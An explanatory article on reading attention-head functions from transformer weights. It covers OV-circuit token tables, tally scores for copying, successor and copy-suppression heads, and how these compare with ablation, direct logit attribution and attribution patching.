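# Reading an attention head's function from its weights: output-value circuits and token tallies

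## How an attention head's weights become a table of input and output tokens

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. A large model has thousands of attention heads. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, released in 2024, has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

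Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it computes with, until its predictions are good. It doesn't assign each head a function, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a head does. They usually run the model on text and record how the head behaves, but they can also use the weights alone. Multiplying a few of the model's matrices together gives a table for each head, with a row for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the head might attend to and a column for every token whose score it might then raise. If the largest value in the row for "Monday" is under "Tuesday", the largest in the row for "Tuesday" is under "Wednesday", and so on through the week, the head probably has something to do with what comes next in a sequence.

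Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out the algebra behind this table in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), using toy models with at most two layers. Elhelo and Geva applied it to six language models, the largest of them Llama-3.1 70B, in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024). Most of the founding results date from between 2021 and 2024 and concern models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

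### From text to logits

A model first splits its text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1 has about 130,000. A token can be a whole word or part of one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is a single token when a space precedes it but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Each row and column of the table corresponds to one of these tokens, which may be a word fragment or include a leading space.

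The embedding matrix E has one row per token, a vector of length d, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

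After the last layer, the unembedding matrix U turns the residual-stream vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the stream and multiplying by U is linear, the logits are a sum of contributions, one from each component. A researcher can therefore study a single head's contribution without first understanding the rest of the model.

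### Where a head attends and what it writes

At each position, a head distributes a total weight of one over that position and the earlier ones. These weights form the attention pattern A, in which A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The head then computes its output in three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual-stream vector x_j at every position by a value matrix W_V, which shrinks the vector from length d to the head's own, much smaller width.
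2. It averages the shrunken vectors, using the attention weights A_ij.
3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, which brings the result back to length d, and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

The averaging acts across positions, while the two matrices act on each vector separately, so the order of these operations does not matter. Elhage and colleagues use this fact to collapse the three steps into one:

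output at position i = Σ_j A_ij · x_j W_OV, with W_OV = W_V W_O

A head thus splits into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit, built from two other matrices, produces the attention pattern and so determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value (OV) circuit, whose matrix is W_OV, determines what the head writes once it attends to a position. *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, an online introduction to the framework, notes that people also use "circuit" for any set of components responsible for a task. Such circuits are typically non-linear and harder to interpret than the two inside a head.

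The split causes errors that can be seen in small models. Suppose a head helps a one-layer model complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases the head attends back to "keep", and what it writes depends only on "keep". It must therefore also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

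Apart from normalisation, discussed below, all of a head's non-linearity is in the QK circuit. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice, first to record every attention pattern and then to reuse those patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model without MLPs, the second run's logits are a linear function of the input tokens. A model with MLPs is not linear as a whole, but each head still is once its attention is fixed, and W_OV then describes everything the head does to its input vectors.

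W_OV is a d-by-d matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions it can carry, is at most the head's internal width. This is because W_V projects the input down to that width before W_O maps it back to d dimensions. Most of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues had 12 heads of width 64 in a residual stream of width 768, so each head could read at most 64 independent directions out of 768 and write to at most 64.

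### Multiplying out the table

W_OV maps one residual-stream vector to another, and a person cannot interpret the individual numbers in these vectors. Applying E before W_OV and U after it makes the input a token and the output a set of token scores, which a person can read.

Take one input token, say "Monday". Its row in the embedding matrix is the vector e. Now suppose that the head gives its full attention to a position holding exactly this vector. The head then writes e W_OV into the residual stream. Multiplying by U gives e W_OV U, a list of logits with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Doing the same for all input tokens at once means replacing the single row e by the whole matrix E:

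M = E W_OV U

If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, E has V rows and d columns, W_OV is d by d, and U has d rows and V columns. The product M, the token-to-token matrix, is V by V. Here is a corner of such a matrix for an imaginary head, with made-up values:

| Attended token | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Tuesday | −0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
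| Wednesday | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Each row shows what the head would add to the logits if it attended fully to that row's token. Each column shows which attended tokens would raise or lower the logit of one particular output token. The entry 3.1 means that full attention to "Monday" adds 3.1 to the logit of "Tuesday"; half attention would add half as much. Some real entries look like noise because tokens can be fragments of words. For example, Elhage and colleagues found a head that, at a "K" with "Israel" earlier in the text, attends back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", the next part of "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

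From here on, rows are inputs and columns are outputs, as in Elhelo and Geva, who write W_VO for the matrix in the middle. Elhage and colleagues multiply in the opposite order, W_U W_OV W_E, which puts the inputs in the columns, as do several later papers. The numbers are the same in both layouts, but "the largest entry in its column" in one paper can correspond to "the largest entry in its row" in another.

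M leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual-stream vector before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that all of this operation except a variable scaling factor can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. Multiplying a whole row by a positive factor doesn't change the order of its entries, so rankings within a row are safer to use than absolute values. M also omits the head's bias terms, which are constants the model adds regardless of the input. It covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, although later layers also read the head's output.

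The most serious simplification is treating the head's input as raw token embeddings. A head in the tenth layer receives a residual stream that nine earlier layers have already added to. Researchers often compensate by replacing E with an effective embedding, the token's representation after the first layer or first MLP. This fixes only part of the mismatch, because the effective embedding still represents each token without its context.

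### Copying, succession and suppression

Copying is the easiest pattern to recognise. If a head raises the score of whatever token it attends to, the large entries of M lie on the main diagonal, where the input and output tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues used the matrices' eigenvalues to judge that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspecting the tables supported this count. Copying heads usually also raise the scores of similar tokens, which appear off the diagonal, though by less.

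*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model whose table is small enough to show in full. The model's vocabulary has eight tokens, six of them names. Its task is to read two names, then one of them again, and answer with the name that occurred only once. In a version with one layer and one head, each name strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers those of the other names, as expected of a good copying head. But the model fails the task, giving each of the two names a probability of about one half, because the head attends to both about equally and copies both. The fault is in the QK circuit, so it can't be seen in M.

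Succession produces a line of large entries one step to the right of the diagonal when the days of the week are listed in order along both sides, as in the table above. The entry for Sunday wraps round to Monday in the bottom left corner. The line is visible only when someone has selected the relevant rows and columns and put them in order, because the days are scattered among tens of thousands of other tokens in the full vocabulary. Reordering the tokens can break up this line, whereas a copying diagonal remains as long as the rows and columns are in the same order.

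Ordering the tokens also works for other relations. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, an online post, reports an experiment with 54 pairs of opposites, listing the first word of every pair and then their partners in the same order. A head that maps words to their opposites shows two parallel lines in the table, one on each side of the main diagonal. Some other heads show a third line on the diagonal itself. They raise the scores of both the attended word and its opposite, which suggests that they respond to the category rather than the contrast.

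Suppression is copying with the sign reversed, so the diagonal entries are strongly negative. The best-known case is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict that a word from the text will occur again, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Using the effective embedding, McDougall and colleagues found that for 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, this would happen by chance for roughly 0.02% of them.

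A head can also combine patterns. One head in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, has a negative main diagonal together with the two positive lines of an antonym head. When attending to "hot", it would lower the logit for "hot" and raise the logit for "cold".

### Why read the weights

Researchers often compare M with two other ways of studying a head, ablation and attribution. Ablation replaces the head's output with zero or its average and measures how the model's output changes. Attribution leaves the model intact and estimates how much the head contributes to a particular prediction. Both methods need prompts, and their results are about those prompts.

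Elhelo and Geva give several reasons for wanting a method that does not depend on running the model on example inputs. A head can behave differently on different inputs, so a test set built around one task may miss its other functions. Finding them all could mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for outsiders if the developer has not released the data. The passages on which a head is most active can also mislead. The matrix M, which is computed from the head's weights, has a row for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens a test set might leave out.

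M has an entry for every pair of input and output tokens, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries for a single head. Pythia 6.9B, one of the mid-sized models that Elhelo and Geva examined, has 1,024 heads. Any one entry takes little computation, because W_OV has low rank and the software can keep the matrices in factored form, but there are far too many entries to read. The number of possible selections of rows is larger still, at 2 to the power of the vocabulary size. Researchers therefore usually start from a relation they already have in mind, such as country and capital, collect pairs of tokens that express it, and look only at the rows for those tokens.

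## Scoring a head by counting its top output tokens

To score a head, a researcher chooses a relation and selects the rows of M for its tokens. The relation predicts one output token for each row, and the head's tally score is the share of rows in which that token ranks near the top. Several groups have published scores of this kind, but their definitions differ so much that their percentages aren't comparable.

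### The procedure

1. State a relation that a head might carry out, such as "maps a country to its capital" or "maps a day to the next day".
2. Collect pairs of source and target tokens that express the relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). Both words must be single tokens in the model's vocabulary, because each row and column of M stands for one token.
3. Choose a vector to represent each source token. The simplest choice is the token's row in the embedding matrix E, but most researchers use an effective embedding.
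4. Multiply this vector by the head's W_OV and then by the unembedding matrix U. The result is the source token's row of M.
5. Decide which output tokens compete. They can be the whole vocabulary or a shorter list, such as the seven days of the week.
6. Rank the competing tokens by their logits. Count a hit if the target comes first, or if it is among the first k, and divide the number of hits by the number of pairs.

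Steps 4 to 6 are then repeated for every head in the model. Elhelo and Geva, who call their method MAPS, write the score for a relation R with a set of pairs D_R as

φ_R(M) = (1 / |D_R|) · Σ_(s,t)∈D_R 1[t ∈ topk(m_s)]

Here m_s is the row of M for the source token s, and topk(m_s) is the set of k output tokens with the largest entries in that row. The bracket equals 1 if the target t is in this set and 0 otherwise. Replacing m_s with −m_s finds heads that suppress the target, because it counts the pairs whose target has one of the k lowest entries.

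Elhelo and Geva collected word pairs for 20 relations from Wikidata, earlier datasets, a list of frequent words and ChatGPT, and checked ChatGPT's pairs by hand. They put a space before every word, because more words are single tokens in that form, and dropped any pair with a word that still split into several tokens. The number of pairs left depended on the tokeniser. For countries and capitals, 45 pairs remained for Llama-3.1, 43 for GPT-2 and 32 for Pythia. They also discarded every set with 30 pairs or fewer, which left English-to-French translation only for Llama-3.1 and removed "year to following year" for that model. Tokenisers mostly assign single tokens to frequent strings, so a tally score describes a head's behaviour on common words.

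### A worked example

Suppose that a head has these entries in M:

| Attended token | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Tue | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Wed | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The largest entry in the Monday row is under Tuesday, and the largest in the Tuesday row is under Wednesday, so both rows are hits. In the Wednesday row, the largest entry is 2.2, under Wednesday, and Thursday is second with 2.0. The top-1 successor tally is therefore 2/3. With k = 2, the Wednesday row is also a hit, so the tally is 3/3.

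We can also score the same three rows for copying. Only Wednesday has its own token at the top, so the top-1 copy tally is 1/3, and it stays at 1/3 for k = 2. At k = 3 it rises to 3/3, because Monday and Tuesday each rank third in their own rows. But with only four columns, a random ordering would put any given token in the top three 75% of the time, so the 3/3 is very weak evidence of copying.

Multiplying every entry by 0.01 changes the Monday row to (0.010, 0.030, 0.020, 0.005), the Tuesday row to (−0.010, 0.005, 0.025, 0.015) and the Wednesday row to (−0.010, −0.005, 0.022, 0.020). The order within each row is the same, so the successor tallies are still 2/3 and 3/3, but the head now has almost no effect on the model's predictions. Adding 3.0 to one token's logit alone multiplies that token's odds by about 20, while adding 0.03 multiplies them by about 1.03. The tally is also computed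 as if the head attended fully to the input token, so a head that never attends to days of the week can still get a perfect score.

Scores computed on prompts can include both quantities. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives each position j the score φ_j = α_j · uᵀw_j, where α_j is the head's attention to the position, w_j is what the head would write if it gave that position all its attention, and u is a direction that represents the answer. Dividing the head's output by 100 also divides φ_j by 100. Computing the score requires a prompt and an answer.

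### Five definitions

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads attended to the correct name, "Mary", and seemed to copy it. To test whether these heads copied names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_OV and by U, and applied the model's final layer normalisation. The head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. For heads that lower the correct name's logit, they reversed the sign of W_OV to compute a negative copy score.

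In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that map a token to the next one in an ordered sequence. Their dataset has eight sequences: the numbers from 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the letters, the days, the months, and the abbreviations of the days and months. Sunday leads back to Monday and December to January, but the other sequences end. A token counts as a hit if its successor has a higher logit than every other token of the same sequence. A head with hits on more than half of the tokens is a successor head.

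Ameisen and Batson (2024), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, repeated this analysis on an 18-layer model with a stricter test. The successor must outrank every token from any of the ordered sequences, which in their dataset included Roman numerals. McDougall and colleagues' count of copy suppression uses the whole vocabulary for both input and output tokens.

| Score | Source tokens | Competing outputs | A hit | Cut-off for naming a head |
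|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy score, Wang and colleagues | Names | Whole vocabulary | The name is in the top 5 | None |
| Successor score, Gould and colleagues | Eight ordered sequences | Tokens of the same sequence | The successor is first | More than 50% |
| Ordinal tally, Ameisen and Batson | Ordered sequences | All ordinal tokens | The successor is first | None |
| Copy-suppression count, McDougall and colleagues | Whole vocabulary | Whole vocabulary | The token itself is among the 10 lowest | None |
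| Relation score, Elhelo and Geva | Pairs for 20 relations | Whole vocabulary | The target is in the top k: 1 for copying and 10 otherwise, or 3 and 25 for Llama-3.1 | 15% |

All five are special cases of one formula. C(s) is the set of output tokens ranked in the row of s, and T(s) is the target token. The score is the share of source tokens s for which T(s) has one of the k largest entries of m_s within C(s). For Gould and colleagues, k is 1, T(s) is the successor of s, and C(s) is the sequence containing s. For McDougall and colleagues, k is 10, T(s) is s itself, C(s) is the vocabulary, and −m_s replaces m_s.

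Scores with the same name can have different formulas. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) also uses a "successor score" for how well a head outputs the next member of a sequence, in a study of prompts such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." A reader comparing two successor scores has to check which inputs, competitors and k each one uses.

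### Which tokens compete

If a head ordered its competing tokens at random, the target would land among the top k with probability k divided by the number of competitors. With k = 1, this is 1/7, or about 14%, for the days of the week and 0.5% for the numbers up to 200. Across the whole dataset of Gould and colleagues, a random ordering would produce about one hit per sequence, or eight hits in roughly 290 tokens. That is just under 3%, far below the 50% cut-off. This estimate ignores the variants of each word with and without a leading space, which the dataset also includes.

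The mix of sequences affects the score more than chance does. About 200 of the 290 tokens are numerals, so a head that incremented numerals perfectly and failed on everything else would score about 69% and qualify as a successor head, while one that was perfect on the seven other sequences but failed on numerals would score about 31% and miss the cut-off. The average can therefore hide which sequences a head handles. Gould and colleagues also plot their best heads' scores for each sequence separately.

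Comparing a token only with others in its own sequence leaves out rivals that a wider list would include. Suppose a head attending to "1" raises "second" most, then "2", then "3". Gould and colleagues' rule would count this as a hit because "second" belongs to another sequence, while Ameisen and Batson would count it as a miss. Such near-equivalents did appear in their best head, where the runners-up behind "2" included "two", "second" and "February".

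When the tally covers the whole vocabulary, the target must also beat tokens unrelated to the relation. A head attending to "Sunday" might raise "morning" and several hundred other words more than it raises any day. If "Monday" is still the highest of the seven days, a tally restricted to the days records a hit and the full tally records a miss. The restricted score measures which day the head raises most, but not whether naming a day is a prominent part of what the head writes. A high restricted score is therefore weaker evidence about the head's main function, although it can reveal a faint pattern that the full tally would miss.

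### Choosing k and the cut-off

A larger vocabulary often contains more tokens for the same word. For "water", Elhelo and Geva list five tokens in GPT-2, mostly variants in capitalisation and spacing, and 13 in Llama-3.1, including German "Wasser" and Spanish "agua". If a head raises all of them together, the one spelling in the dataset can easily fall out of the top ten. Elhelo and Geva therefore used k = 25 for Llama-3.1 and k = 10 for the other models. These cutoffs are about equally strict relative to vocabulary size, since 25 out of 130,000 and 10 out of 50,000 are both about 0.02%. For copying, they chose smaller values, 3 and 1, to make the test harder.

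A cut-off of 15% is far above the chance level of 0.02%, but that level assumes that the head orders the vocabulary at random, and trained heads don't. Wang and colleagues compared their three copying heads with the average head in GPT-2 Small, which has a copy score below 20%. A random ordering would put a name in the top five only 0.01% of the time. The other heads in the same model are therefore a more informative standard than uniform chance.

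Elhelo and Geva checked their 15% cut-off against random matrices to see whether a matrix could score well simply because related words have similar embeddings. For each layer, they drew as many random matrices as the layer has heads, with the same average and spread of values as the trained ones, and ran the full analysis on them. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 trained heads. They note that this result would also have justified a lower cut-off, and that they chose 15% to require a head to encode a substantial part of the relation.

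Comparison with random matrices is a poor way to detect heads that score well by promoting the same tokens for every input. A head that raised the same ten capitals for every country, without matching capitals to countries, would score 10/43, or 23%, with k = 10 and the 43 pairs for GPT-2. With k = 25 and the 45 pairs for Llama-3.1, such a head could reach 56%. The problem is worse for relations with few possible answers. The "noun to pronoun" set has 253 pairs for GPT-2, such as (Anna, she) and (viewers, they), and a head that always put the common pronouns in its top ten would get nearly all of them right. A random matrix is very unlikely to favour one category of words like this, so it would pass the check whether or not trained heads did so.

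Shuffling the targets, so that each country is paired with another country's capital, would reveal such a head. If the score hardly changes, the head promotes capitals in general, and if it falls sharply, the head matches countries with their own capitals. A top-1 rule within a short sequence has less of this problem, because a head that promoted the same day for every input would get only one of the seven days right.

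The number of hits needed to reach the 15% cut-off also depends on the size of the dataset. A head needs seven correct capitals out of 45 in Llama-3.1, but only five correct translations out of 32 for English to French. One more or one fewer hit changes the translation score by three percentage points, so a slightly different list of words could easily move a head from just above the cut-off to just below it, or the reverse.

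### Pairs with more than one right answer

The formula allows each source token one target, but words often have several. In the experiment above with 54 pairs of opposites, the best head in Pythia-1b mapped "loud" to "soft". Many English speakers would accept this answer, but it counted as an error because the dataset pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard". Even a perfect antonym head would lose points on such a list. The restriction to words in the dataset doesn't help, because "soft" is one of them.

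Elhelo and Geva dealt with part of this problem when they cleaned their data. For seven relations, including antonyms and past tenses, they removed pairs whose source token was already the source of another pair. Each word then has only one target in the list, but that target can still be one of several good answers. With a larger k, "quiet" still counts if it ranks second behind "soft", but more heads that promote a whole category also pass. Succession avoids most of this problem because "Tuesday" is the only day that follows "Monday". For synonyms or opposites, a low score can be due to the word list as much as to the head.

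### Bias terms and layer normalisation

M leaves out the head's biases. If the value step has a bias b_V, a head that attends fully to a vector x outputs (x W_V + b_V) W_O. The extra term, b_V W_O, is the same for every token, so after unembedding it would add the same list of logits to every row of M.

A fixed list can change the ranking. If it adds 0.3 to the Thursday column of the worked example and nothing elsewhere, Thursday rises to 2.3 in the Wednesday row and overtakes Wednesday. The top tokens in the other two rows stay the same, so the top-1 successor tally rises from 2/3 to 3/3. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that the missing biases may affect their estimates and leave including them to future work. The omission matters most for a head whose entries in M are close together, because a small constant can reorder them.

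Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average, divides by the vector's standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The division doesn't change the ranking within a row, just as multiplying by 0.01 didn't. The gains can change the ranking because they stretch some coordinates more than others. The bias acts like the constant list above.

Researchers therefore either apply the normalisation explicitly or move its learned parts into the neighbouring matrices. Wang and colleagues applied the model's final normalisation to the head's output. McDougall and colleagues used software that rewrites the weights so that the remaining operation only rescales. The rescaling also matters before an MLP, because an MLP is non-linear and doubling its input doesn't simply double its output. Elhelo and Geva therefore applied the normalisation that precedes the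 first MLP before passing embeddings through it.

### Replacing the raw embedding

The choice of input vector can determine whether a tally detects anything. In many models, raw embeddings work poorly for heads in later layers.

Part of the reason is that some models, including GPT-2 Small, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Each token's vector must then both represent the token as input and serve as the direction that raises its logit. In a model with no layers, the logits would be E Eᵀ, which is symmetric, so "York" after "New" would get the same logit as "New" after "York". The model needs to transform the embedding before it can predict well, and the first MLP can do this for each token separately.

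To test how much the rest of GPT-2 Small depends on the raw embedding, McDougall and colleagues subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. Across 3,000 documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't need the raw embedding once the first MLP has processed it. A tally that feeds raw embeddings to a head in layer 10 therefore gives it a vector the model doesn't need there.

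Their effective embedding is the output of the first MLP when it receives only the token's embedding, with the first attention layer switched off. With this in place of E, the table becomes

M_eff = MLP₀(E) W_OV U

where MLP₀ is the first MLP, applied to each row of E. Sharing one matrix can't be the only reason why this helps, because Elhelo and Geva also used the first MLP for the Pythia models, which have separate matrices for embedding and unembedding.

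To study what the first MLP contributes, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on its outputs for tokens from ordered sequences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks vectors down into a small number of reusable features. Several features corresponded to the last digit of a token's position in its sequence. The feature for 2, for instance, was present in "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". They also trained a linear classifier on numerals alone to identify the last digit, and it was right for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences. W_OV is a single fixed matrix, so it can increment both months and numerals more easily if they represent position in the same way. However, the features did not work for days or letters, and three of the classifier's eight errors were Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

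The first MLP may therefore already perform the step from Monday to Tuesday, with the head only passing on the result. Gould and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with the Tuned Lens, a method that estimates the best prediction available from a model's intermediate vectors. From the first MLP's output alone, the lens gave the successor in less than 1% of cases and mostly returned common continuations, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". The first MLP makes the position easier to use, but incrementing it requires the head's own weights.

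### Versions of the effective embedding

Researchers use different vectors. Gould and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues use the first MLP's output alone. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, add the raw embedding to that output, giving e + MLP₀(LN(e)), where LN is layer normalisation. They listed the ten highest outputs of three heads in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and report that this vector worked better than the raw embedding. The sum is closer to what later layers receive, since the residual stream still contains the embedding. The deletion test in GPT-2 Small suggests that including the embedding makes little difference, at least in that model.

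How well MLP₀(E) matches the running model depends on the architecture. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the token's embedding, and its output for that token is the same in every text. In GPT-2, the first MLP comes after the first attention layer and also takes that layer's output, so switching the attention off gives the MLP an input it would not normally receive. In the experiment on opposites, producing usable vectors required the first attention block as well as the first MLP.

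For Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model they studied, Elhelo and Geva got better results without the first MLP, so they used raw embeddings. They don't explain why this worked better. They did use the first MLP for Llama-3.1 8B, so the exception doesn't apply to the whole family. A method that works for GPT-2 therefore may not work for a new model. The representation is also another setting that researchers adjust, and differences in scores between models may partly reflect how well it suits each model. A head in the first layer always needs the raw embedding because it runs before the first MLP.

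Wang and colleagues, like Ameisen and Batson, instead ran the model on text and recorded the residual stream after the first MLP. This vector contains everything that later layers would receive at that point, including the first attention layer's output, so it also depends on the surrounding text. Ameisen and Batson passed whole ordered sequences through the model, and in "1 2 3 4" the first layer's heads can attend from "4" back to "3" and add information about "3". The row computed for "4" may then partly reflect that the text is a counting sequence.

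A tally built on such vectors is no longer strictly a reading of the weights. The head being scored still doesn't run, and the calculation still assumes full attention to one position. But researchers have to choose the text, and different choices could give the same head different scores. Running each token by itself would remove the influence of neighbouring tokens, but it would also put every token in first position, which many heads attend to when no other position is relevant. Elhelo and Geva avoided single-token inputs for this reason when they tested heads on prompts.

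All these versions leave out what the layers between the first MLP and the head add to the residual stream. Ameisen and Batson still report sensible results, even for heads in late layers.

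## What a tally, an ablation and an attribution each measure

A tally does not measure how strongly a head attends to the source token, how large the entries of M are, or how later layers respond to the head's output. Ablation and attribution measure some of these, so their results can differ from a tally's even when every calculation is correct.

### The direct contribution to a logit difference

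Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually measure the difference between two logits, one for the correct answer and one for a rival. Suppose that a head attends to a source token s, that t is the correct answer and that r is the rival. The head's direct contribution to the difference is

α · (M[s, t] − M[s, r]) / σ

Here α is the head's attention weight on s, M[s, t] is the entry in row s and column t, and σ is the scale by which the final layer normalisation divides the residual stream. The difference between the two entries is the head's margin. In the worked example above, the Monday row has 3.0 under Tuesday and 2.0 under Wednesday, so the margin is 1.0. With an attention weight of 0.5 and a scale of 2, the head would add 0.25 to the logit difference.

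A top-1 hit means that the margin is positive against every competing token, however small it is. Neither α nor σ enters the calculation.

A logit difference, by contrast, compares the correct token with only one rival. The Wednesday row of the same example is a miss because Thursday's 2.0 is below Wednesday's 2.2, but Thursday is still 2.5 above Tuesday. A head can therefore help with a prediction even when its row counts as a miss.

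On a real prompt, the head attends to several positions, and each holds a residual-stream vector x_j that depends on the context. Direct logit attribution uses these actual vectors. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give for each position, with σ added, the head's contribution is

Σ_j α_j · x_j W_OV (u_t − u_r) / σ

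where u_t and u_r are the columns of U for the two tokens. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses such position-by-position terms to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

The positions a head attends to matter as well as its total contribution to the logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes heads that strongly raised the correct answer's logit, but mostly by attending outside the passage that contained the answer. Ablating these heads harmed retrieval no more than ablating random heads did.

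M also can't show when a head will attend to a token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"). A limited set of heads carried out the step from small to large, and their attention depended partly on features representing "opposite" at the position where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

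### Direct and indirect effects

An ablation also measures what happens after the head writes its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses three definitions from causal inference. Let z be the head's output on a prompt and z′ the output that replaces it.

- The total effect is the change in the logit difference when z′ replaces z and all later layers recompute their outputs.
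- The direct effect is the change when z′ replaces z only in the final sum, while every later head and MLP keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change that comes through the later heads and MLPs.

If we count each effect as the intact value minus the ablated value, a helpful head has a positive effect, and

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

This is exact if σ stays fixed, because the logits are then a sum of the components' contributions. Under zero ablation, the direct effect equals the head's direct logit attribution. Gould and colleagues measured direct effects for their successor heads by subtracting the head's output at the end of the model and adding the ablated output.

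A head can directly affect a prediction only through what it writes at the position where the prediction is made. Anything it writes at an earlier position needs another head to carry it forward. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". One group of heads first marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and another group later uses this mark to find the name. When the researchers removed the mark from the second group's QK circuits, the model suggested generic aunts' names instead. The first group is essential here, but it doesn't write the answer, so we shouldn't expect a copying tally to identify it.

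McGrath and colleagues measured the total and direct effects of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect was direct because few later components remained to pass it on.

Late heads can still act indirectly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, reports that some late heads in a Gemma model had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them changed the output because they acted through later MLPs. Their effects were limited, and no single attention head accounted for the wrong sign.

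The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, but it can give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that differs from the average. If a head raises the logits of the same ten capitals whichever country the prompt mentions, mean ablation over prompts about countries would leave this contribution in place. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another prompt, so the result can vary with the prompt chosen, and researchers average over several.

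| Method | Attention weight | Size of the margin | Effects through later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | Not included | Only whether it is positive | Not included |
| Direct logit attribution | Included | Included | Not included |
| Ablation | Included | Included | Included |
| Attribution patching | Included | Included | Estimated from a gradient |

### Deriving attribution patching

Ablating every head separately takes at least one run of the model per head, and more to get a result for each position. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times as fast as patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads.

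Let f(z) be the logit difference as a function of one head's output, with the prompt and everything before the head held fixed. Replacing z by z′ changes the output by δ = z′ − z. A Taylor expansion around z gives

f(z + δ) − f(z) = ∇f(z) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The gradient ∇f(z) says how fast the logit difference changes for a small change in each coordinate of z, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how this rate itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

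estimated change = ∇f(z) · (z′ − z)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads, and two forward passes give their original and replacement outputs. Each head's estimate then takes a multiplication and a sum. With z′ = 0, the formula estimates the effect of zero ablation.

The estimate is exact if f is linear along the straight path from z to z′. The direct term is linear when σ is fixed, because the head's output passes only through the unembedding. Any error then comes from the indirect term, where the changed output passes through the attention softmax and the non-linear functions in later MLPs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise traced most of the error to the network after the patched component.

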